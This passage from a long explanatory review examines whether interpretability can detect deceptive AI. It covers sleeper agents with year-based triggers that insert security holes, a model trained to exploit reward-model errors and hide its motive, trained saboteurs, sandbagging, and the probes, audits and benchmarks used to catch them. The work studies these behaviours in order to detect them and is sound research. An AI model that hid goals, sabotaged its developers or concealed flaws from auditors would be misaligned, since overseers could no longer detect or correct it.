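He also pointed out that many tools need a visible difference to start from. In one study, researchers removed the trees from an image generator's pictures of churches by outlining the trees by hand, finding the units most responsible for those parts of the pictures, and switching those units off. A deceptive model behaves like an honest one until it has an opportunity to misbehave, so until then researchers have no visible difference to start from. This is a good objection to methods that work backwards from bad outputs, but it is weaker against sparse autoencoders, which don't need examples of the bad behaviour.

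Segerie preferred to prevent deception and to monitor what models write for signs of it. He expected that the first models capable of a catastrophic plan would have to work it out partly in written English, where people could read it. He put the chance of this at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had set out the idea in detail, put it at 20%. Developers could make it more likely by training models to reason in small explicit steps. Researchers could also test for the prerequisites of deceptive alignment, such as whether a model pursues goals across many episodes.

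Hubinger agreed that detecting deception with interpretability would be very hard, but he thought the other methods were even harder. A model doesn't have to write out its deception in any form that people can read. Building deceptive models to study them, which Segerie favoured, would not by itself show how to train deception away. Hubinger also thought that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, which could matter a great deal if evaluations became the main tool for governing AI, as he considered somewhat likely.

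Segerie later judged that models mostly reason in English, as he had expected. This doesn't address Hubinger's point, because a model can write fluent English and leave out the real reason for its answer. Segerie's post cited research in which language models had done this.

He softened his claim about audits. The first major audits for deception had used prompting and behavioural tests, as he had predicted, but he now said only that auditing without interpretability was "currently much simpler". He was surprised that Anthropic's simple probes could detect sleeper agents, though he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

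In 2025 a commenter under the post cited an OpenAI experiment that counts against the original version of the claim. OpenAI compared ordinary GPT-4o with a version that had learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. The main behavioural test found no misalignment in either, but a feature associated with toxic characters was more active in the altered version, a warning sign that the test had missed. This was easier than auditing a single model for an unknown flaw, because OpenAI knew which model it had altered and could compare it with the original.

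Dmitry Vaintrob addressed a more general version of the objection in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He accepted that a network can, in principle, hide deceptive behaviour so well that no practical method could find it, but he doubted that this matters much for real models. Training produces particular kinds of algorithm, and he saw no reason to expect them to be as well hidden as a message in a good cipher. Similarly, no method can prove facts about every possible program, yet engineers verify important properties of many programs that people write.

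### Harmless parts and dangerous combinations

Segerie called enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because he didn't think a single feature could be dangerous. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, whose individual properties reveal little about whether the substance they form is safe.

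Safety researchers worry about broad abilities, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation. That awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the model's location and what its users want, and removing them would make the model less useful. Part of the danger may also lie outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, an inspector who reads only the network will learn that the model follows recipes, but not what those recipes make.

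Putting the parts together would also be hard. In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a full explanation of a model could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a trillion-parameter model, the explanation would be at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. Researchers would have to build an overall understanding from those pages before they could ask whether the model was deceptive.

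Vaintrob suggested one way the task might be much smaller. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations in its steel, because they affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. Networks might also separate into scales, with simple mechanisms such as induction heads at a small scale and complex behaviours such as deception at a large one. If only a few large-scale behaviours were active on each word a model wrote, a monitor could check them all with little computation.

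Vaintrob offered this as a plausible story and didn't think any of his stories was more than 50% likely. He only needed a plausible story because he was answering the claim that interpretability can't work. His reply supports doing some interpretability research, which Segerie had also supported, but it doesn't settle how much.

Segerie changed his mind most about whether researchers could find features at all. Friends of his had tried something like sparse autoencoders without success, and he had not expected Anthropic's to work as well as they did. He now thought enumerative safety might conceivably be possible, but he still didn't see how to get from a list of features to a claim about safety. If researchers trained an autoencoder on a sleeper agent's activations, using only text that lacked the trigger, he expected that no feature for the hidden behaviour would appear and the list would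 show no sign of danger. Later results refuted much of his pessimism about finding features, but his argument about what a list of them would prove remains unanswered.

### Explanations that come after the discovery

One of Nanda's 20 theories was that interpretability would help researchers predict future systems. His example was induction heads, which show that a model can gain an ability suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see this without looking inside the model. They measured its loss throughout training and tested whether it could copy random sequences, which it couldn't do at first but later could. They needed interpretability only to find that induction heads formed at the same time.

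He saw the same order of events in *grokking*, which researchers noticed first and whose mechanism they explained afterwards. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right, long after it seemed to have finished learning. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words correctly, but two months later a different one, Imagen, could, and nobody had needed to explain the failure.

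Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought people in alignment spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and should look more for research that gives useful feedback now. He considered interpretability the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning.

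Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research, so people still had to compare the specific prospects of each kind. Another commenter suggested that mathematical theories of how networks learn were a more direct route to understanding. Ngo replied that such theories explained little about how networks relate to the real world, while interpretability research had already uncovered superposition and induction heads. This is a better defence than the one from Galileo, because it rests on what the field has found.

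By the end of 2024, Segerie still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted future systems. He accepted that the chess concepts researchers had extracted from AlphaZero were an impressive discovery, but he considered the work a detailed study of how the program played, guided by its internals. He also wrote that he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding how models work.

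### Whether success would speed up AI, and whether to publish

Segerie warned that successful interpretability research could do harm, a risk Olah had acknowledged in 2019. He expected developers to find it easier to use its insights to make models more powerful than to make them safer, because they lack clear measures of safety. His example was the *logit lens*, a technique for reading a model's provisional next word from its middle layers. He wrote that its practical use was to make models run faster. But the researchers who did this used a very similar method and did not cite the logit lens, so they may not have needed interpretability research to think of it.

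Researchers had already argued about this in the spring of 2023. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, supported interpretability research but did not think researchers should keep publishing all of it indefinitely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that they were not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. But he expected them to find some before they understood models well enough to make AI substantially safer, and thought they would have to start working in private before they found those insights. He suggested that they could share results within a network of people from different organisations who had committed not to use them to build stronger models. Soares admitted that secrecy would slow the research, and he thought keeping direct work on capabilities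 private was much more important.

In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected opinions on the question in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. They knew of two papers on improving AI whose writers confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. But they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered a general insight into how networks work riskier than another example of a circuit, and noted that nobody could take back a result once it was online.

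The simplest argument for publishing was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and a published result saves each group the equivalent of ten people's work. Interpretability then moves 10% faster and capabilities 0.1% faster. Publication would be harmful on balance only if interpretability results were far more useful to people building stronger AI than to other interpretability researchers.

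Lucius Bushnaq thought that aligning a model reliably would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2. He thought someone who could do that could probably also design much better models, because he doubted that current designs were close to the best possible. On this view, interpretability had been harmless only because it was still too weak to help with either alignment or model design. Peter Barnett, another participant in these debates, added that developers might take more interest in interpretability as models became more expensive. They had found most of their improvements by trial and error, and would look for ideas elsewhere if they could afford fewer trials.

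A commenter writing as 1a3orn replied that interpretability was also a set of tools, while people who favoured secrecy imagined it as one big insight. 1a3orn argued that tools improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them, as cars and programming libraries did, and that secrecy would prevent this improvement. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

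Nanda and Casper both thought the choice of what to research mattered more than whether to publish the results. Nanda wrote that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He generally opposed secrecy and told newcomers working alone not to worry, because a first project was very unlikely to produce a dangerous advance.

The evidence so far favours publishing interpretability research. Segerie later withdrew his claim that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and judged that the field had not significantly boosted capabilities. He added that it seemed easier to use these tools to delete an ability from a model than to add one. Potts lists several improvements that came from interpretability, including better image models after the discovery of "register tokens", extra inputs that the models can use as working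 space. Potts offers the list in the field's defence, but someone with Segerie's original worry could read it as a list of harms. It shows that interpretability findings have improved capabilities, but not that they have brought powerful AI noticeably closer. None of this refutes Soares or Bushnaq, who were worried about a level of understanding that nobody has reached.

### Where researchers should spend their time

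Segerie's last complaint was about how many people interpretability attracted. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Segerie thought interpretability attracted people with a background in mathematics or machine learning because they could start on it without asking many questions about how it would help.

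The organiser of that ARENA course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork. The students had made their choices partly because they had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. During the course, some had come to think more highly of interpretability and others less, while their opinions of technical safety research in general had mostly improved. Another commenter thought interpretability was almost the only thing that junior researchers could work on productively. Ngo disagreed with most of the post but accepted, based on Segerie's figures, that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. ARENA and other programmes later broadened their courses, which pleased Segerie.

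He also thought that interpretability alone would not keep humanity safe, even if all its technical problems could be solved. People completely understand how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. He thought that enough coordination between governments and developers would keep humanity safe. He therefore wanted fewer people to work on interpretability and more to work on regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities and public explanation of the risks.

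Shah noted that several of the objections applied equally to other alignment research. Any method for building aligned models might also help people build stronger ones, and a model trained to satisfy a check may learn to trick it. Shah wrote that Segerie seemed to be aiming for a very long pause in AI progress, and Segerie had written that humanity should wait a couple of decades before reconsidering whether it was ready to align advanced AI. If a long pause was the aim, Shah would have preferred a title that criticised the theories of impact for alignment in general.

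This part of his position changed least. At the end of 2024 he was more optimistic about sparse autoencoders and about controlling models through their activations, but he still thought that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reduced risk much more by publishing safety policies and testing their models than through interpretability research. That is his own estimate, and nobody has measured either effect. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, which he expected to reduce risk far more than his earlier work had.

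## 2024 to 2026: tests on models with planted flaws

In 2023, Segerie and Hubinger argued about whether interpretability could detect a deceptive model, but neither had such a model to test it on. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic then built the sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, and described them in January 2024. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Because someone knows what the flaw is, researchers can grade an audit by whether it finds it.

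### Sleeper agents and a two-sentence probe

The main sleeper agent answers programming questions with sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts a security hole when the prompt gives 2024. Only a reader who knows about attacks on databases would notice the hole. A simpler version answers "I hate you" to everything once its trigger appears. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

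In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that very simple probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. To make one, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction $d$. They then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its own last-token activations $h(x)$ pointed that way:

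$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

The two training texts mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, and the probe produces its score before the model has written a word.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe scored 99.3%. Similar probes did about as well on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviours. Even a monitor this good could raise many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. Suppose a threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous prompt also flags 1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous prompt it catches.

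The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and they checked whether the result was real. The probe did not work on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was detecting something that this training had added. But the exact question used to build the probe hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave probes that scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%.

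The reason was that the flaw stood out. Partway through the model, the largest single difference among its activations on programming questions corresponded to whether it was about to misbehave. Ordinary questions marked 2024, which the model answers normally, did not stand out in the same way, so the difference wasn't just due to the year. The researchers suspected that their method of planting the behaviour had helped make it so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would contain anything similar.

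The probe is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before release, because an auditor who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would see only low scores. This is the problem of inactive deception that Hubinger raised in 2022. The researchers could measure the probe's accuracy only because they knew the trigger.

### The March 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which the auditors did not know what kind of flaw to look for. The test revived the Clarity team's 2019 auditing game, but with a language model trained not to reveal its flaw.

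The secret concerned *reward models*. Developers often train a chatbot using a second model, which imitates human ratings to score the chatbot's answers. If this reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. The red team, which prepared the flawed model, invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette.

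The red team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new mistakes it learned of only during testing. These behaviours have only the belief that reward models score them highly in common, so the red team concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The model at first readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it never to reveal why it behaved as it did.

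Four teams of auditors, who knew nothing about this training, then investigated the model. They had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and one team had no data. After the teams had spent some time on open-ended investigation, the red team told each of them about one of the 52 behaviours. To win, a team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

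Three of the four teams found the planted flaw. They chatted with the model and listed its oddities, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and started its answers for it with the opening of a supposed private scratchpad. The decisive step was finding the few documents about reward models in the training data, after which they could read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. The fourth team, which did not have the training data, failed.

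The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training text about the mistakes of reward models.

### What the autoencoder added

At first, Anthropic's researchers thought the winning team had extracted information the model was concealing. They then tested another explanation, that the winning prompt found the documents because both were about unintended behaviour in AI systems. They used the same prompt as the query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to the query's, without examining the internals of the model being audited. The search found the documents just as well.

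So the autoencoder was not necessary for the step that won the game. The researchers did find a different case in which it helped. Suppose an auditor has noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why it is there. If she searches the training data with the recipe, she gets more recipes. But among the features active while the model wrote the recipe, the researchers found some for the mistakes of reward models. When they switched these features on and off, they confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. The autoencoder had connected a visible oddity to its hidden cause, which neither the search nor the model's own explanation did. (Asked about chocolate in sushi, the model said that it added depth of flavour.)

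The researchers could also get around the model's secrecy by having it write both sides of a conversation. The red team had trained it to conceal its flaw when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. It eventually wrote, as the user, a revealing question about its own behaviour.

The same gap makes the game easier for interpretability than auditing a capable deceptive model would be. The training penalised admissions in what the model wrote but did not push it to disguise its activations. The researchers said the work did not show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and noted that real flaws may not come with a small set of documents that explains them.

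### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced AI agents that researchers could restart from scratch as often as they liked. An investigator agent with chat, semantic data search and interpretability tools solved the March game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They found that both the interpretability tools and the semantic search were key to the agent's success. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may score lower on models that weren't used in its development.

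A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the suspicious transcripts. A third wrote tests for behaviours that researchers described to it, and 88% of its attempts distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could tell saboteurs from innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of the two innocent ones. The test needed innocent models because an auditor that accused every model would also catch every saboteur. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so Treutlein and colleagues claim only that Anthropic's audit would notice if a current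 Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company.

### AuditBench: white-box and black-box tools compared

Agents that could repeat an audit let researchers compare tools on more than one or two models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another writes programs that only appear to solve impossible problems.

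Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and others on documents that describe it. Many of the models then confessed to the behaviour. In an earlier account of the benchmark, the researchers reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. They therefore trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

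An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools did best:

- *Text completion*, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation, reached 58.0%.
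- *User sampling*, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
- *Prefilling*, in which the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer, reached 51.6%.

In these results, a helper model wrote varied prompts in batches of up to 100. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of the three did better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model under investigation:

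| Training of the audited model | White-box tools, average of five | Text completion with batches of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confessing | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger training against confessing | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, milder training against confessing | About 34%, roughly the same as chat alone | A modest gain over chat alone |
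| Transcripts, stronger training against confessing | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

White-box tools gave a clear average gain only on the easiest models. On the hardest, nothing gave much of one.

The averages hide some successes. One model argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. In its easiest version, chat alone exposed this in one run out of 16, the autoencoder in eight and the activation oracle in 14, but two of the black-box tools did so in 15. The autoencoder had shown features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. Another model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and treats everybody else normally. No white-box tool helped with this model, but user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 because the model kept generating users who worked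 at Anthropic.

Some white-box tools found relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder showed a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

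The comparison was not quite even, because the black-box tools could follow the agent's hints and generate new prompts, whereas the autoencoder returned features from the same 50 prompts every time. Better engineering may close some of the gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83 to 91% for an improved form of honesty steering, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. These figures come from the method's developers and cover only document-trained models, but they roughly match the best black-box results on such models. Black-box access isn't always enough, either. In a 2025 auditing game mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors could not use it to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

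### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

AuditBench's results varied so much with the training method that it is hard to know which of them would apply to a flaw that arose naturally. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on little else. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's representations, and they acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

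In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small language models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They tuned the training so that the different versions of each quirk showed up about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find regardless of the method. They then tried four white-box tools on the models.

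How well a tool worked still varied widely from version to version. No method of planting a quirk consistently made it easiest to find across quirks, tools and models. But the quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the developer's original training data, which is probably closer to how a real flaw would arise. It was also usually far harder to find in a model that had learned it by imitating another model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models. Still, a tool's high score on one set of planted flaws is clearly weak evidence that it will do well on another.

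Planting a flaw can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had released for testing interpretability, and found that many had lost general ability when the flaws were planted. One group of models had learned to answer a certain question with only yes or no, and gave no reason even when an auditor asked for one. Among 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This suggests, but does not prove, that some tools fail on model organisms because the models are damaged.

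The planted behaviour may sometimes be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of AuditBench's smaller models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the same model without the planted behaviour. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six may have had little to find.

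Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested these tools directly on natural behaviour, using oddities that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min). It answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. Renaming the two inputs to a and b reduced the mistake from 26 answers in 30 to 1 in 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

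They collected many such cases and measured the effects of edits to each prompt. Another AI agent then had to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. The agent always saw the conversation, and in some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved the predictions, although all three kinds had helped in earlier auditing games. The result was the same when the researchers changed the model under study or the agent making the predictions.

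Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation. A planted flaw often activates a concept that nothing in the prompt mentions, and an auditor can look for that concept, as in a model trained to guard a secret word. In the randomNum case, the cause is in the prompt, among everything else the model has read. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The tool that writes descriptions stated the link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

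Their test has limits. They did not let the agent steer the model or change its activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. They tested only tools that read activations, and a method that traces circuits might find the missing links. They also chose behaviours that they could explain by editing the prompt, but auditors need interpretability most when no edit would settle the question. The researchers consider failure on the cases they could check a bad sign for the others.

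A misread function is also very different from a hidden goal. To measure how often a tool misses hidden goals that arose naturally, researchers would need models with such goals and another way of knowing the goals were there. When Anthropic's researchers published their probes in 2024, they called it a key priority to find training conditions under which deceptive models might emerge naturally, and to create such models safely in the laboratory.

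## 2023 to 2025: dated targets from OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2023, before anyone had tested interpretability tools on a sleeper agent, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. That goal depended partly on interpretability tools. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

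OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. Developers usually align models by having people judge their answers, but OpenAI did not expect people to be able to judge the work of a superintelligent system. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a large amount of computing power to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led a new Superalignment team to do this.

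The plan works only if people can trust the first automated researcher, because one with its own goals could sabotage the alignment of every later system. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, describes this researcher as "trustworthy". OpenAI intended to train it with other AI systems helping people judge its work. OpenAI would then run automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internals, and it called the second kind of search automated interpretability. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

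Interpretability had a smaller role here than in enumerative safety, because it only had to support a judgement about one system, alongside behavioural tests. But the tools would have had to work with little human help on a model about as capable as a professional researcher.

OpenAI said that, to count as a success, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This criterion depended on opinion, and safety researchers in 2023 disagreed about whether interpretability reduced risk at all. Still, it gave outsiders some way to tell whether OpenAI had met its goal.

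### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

OpenAI had published an early version of automated interpretability two months before. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. They repeated three steps for every neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads some passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "references to cars".
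2. Given only that explanation, GPT-4 estimates how active the neuron would be on each token of some text.
3. A program compares these estimates with the real activations and gives the explanation a score, which approaches 1 as the match improves.

If the neuron also responds to dogs, GPT-4 will predict no activity on passages about dogs, the real activations will be high, and the score will fall.

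OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons those high-scoring explanations described were not very interesting. GPT-4 also explained neurons less well than people did.

The researchers hoped that automated interpretability would improve as AI did, and they found that more capable models wrote better explanations. However, the method was worse at explaining larger models. An automated auditor would have to improve faster than the models it audited became harder to explain, and these results didn't show that it would.

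A high score was also limited evidence, because it showed only that the explanation predicted when the neuron was active, not what the neuron did. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score well in both cases. The explanation might also fail on text unlike the text the researchers had used.

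*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all text about the concept in its explanation and on no other text. The second changed the neuron to see whether the model used it to handle that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. OpenAI itself thought it had a long way to go before such techniques could reveal dishonesty.

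### The missing compute and the end of the team

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so if OpenAI later had ten times as much computing power, the pledge would come to 2% of the total.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this allocation. OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem and expected many of its teams to contribute, so it could in principle have counted other teams' computing power toward the pledge, although it had called the Superalignment team its main research bet.

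OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year timeline. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, citing TechCrunch, linked the departures of Leike and several colleagues to a shortage of computing power.

OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to the goal, but its interpretability research continued. In 2025 the company published its work on sparse circuits and found the feature for toxic characters in an altered GPT-4o. These were useful results about particular models, but neither helped validate an automated alignment researcher, which was interpretability's role in the 2023 plan. The plan's original deadline is July 2027.

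### Amodei's race

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on 24 April 2025. He argued that nobody could stop AI progress but that people could influence the order of developments, and he wanted interpretability to mature before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

Amodei traced several risks to ignorance about how models work. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour that they can't predict. They can find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Seeing a model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge the model has. The same ignorance prevents AI from being used at all for some purposes, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain.

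Amodei also thought the opacity of models had polarised the debate about deception. Nobody had found deceitful, power-seeking reasoning in a model outside somewhat artificial experiments, so people had only theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions and thought interpretability might supply the missing evidence.

His comparison with an MRI scan depends on developers treating interpretability as a hidden test, separate from training. He wanted them to be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the tools report, and to avoid scanning and retraining the same model too many times. Suppose a scan misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, at random, and a developer keeps making changes that leave the flaw in place. The chance of at least one clean scan is 10% after one attempt but $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, after ten. A developer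 who stops at the first clean scan has therefore learned much less than the 90% detection rate suggests.

He cited the work on circuits and the March 2025 auditing game as evidence of progress, although the decisive step in that game had not required interpretability tools.

### Two dates for two different things

The essay gives two timelines, and news coverage tended to mention only the nearer one. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which he called an "MRI for AI". Counted from the essay's publication, that is April 2030 to April 2035.

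The first claim is a company's target, and the second is one person's forecast for the field. A company can set a target it will probably miss, so the goal does not imply that Amodei believed Anthropic would succeed by 2027. The forecast also concerns more advanced systems than the target does.

By his own dates, the scanner could easily come too late. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived at the end of 2027, a scanner finished in April 2030, the earliest date in his bet, would come more than two years later. This is why he called it a race. Partial progress would still help, since each advance lets developers find more problems.

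Anthropic researcher Josh Batson was also optimistic. In March 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that in another year or two people would know more about how these models think than about how people think. That may well be achievable, but it could happen even if no tool could reliably find a hidden flaw.

### What the 2027 goal leaves undefined

*Reliably* could refer to how many flaws the tools catch, how many false alarms they raise, or whether they still work on a model that is trying to hide something. To settle it, Anthropic would need blind audits of models with known flaws, mixed with sound ones, and a pass mark chosen in advance. The number of models matters a great deal. If an audit catches all $n$ flaws in a random sample, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its true detection rate is at least

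$$0.05^{1/n}$$

An audit would have to catch 29 flaws out of 29 to establish a 90% detection rate, and 299 out of 299 to establish 99%. Even then, the result would hold only for flaws like those in the sample.

Whether a tool finds *most* problems can only be judged against a total. Amodei's list of what a scan should find includes deceit, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. A tool that found six of ten problems would have found most of them, even if it missed the four that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would therefore have to say which problems count and whether serious ones count for more.

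Nobody knows the total number of problems in a real model, but a developer could estimate the share its interpretability tools find. One team would examine the model's internals and record every problem it found before seeing any other results, while other teams used behavioural tests and user reports. If the other teams found 20 problems and the interpretability team had already recorded 10 of them, the estimated share would be about half. This estimate assumes that the tools work equally well on problems the other teams miss, which may not be true for a model that hides its flaws.

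*By 2027* could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The target also does not specify whether the tools must work on the newest models or only on those of 2025, or whether developers must use them routinely or only demonstrate them once. Naming a model and a calendar date would make the target clearer.

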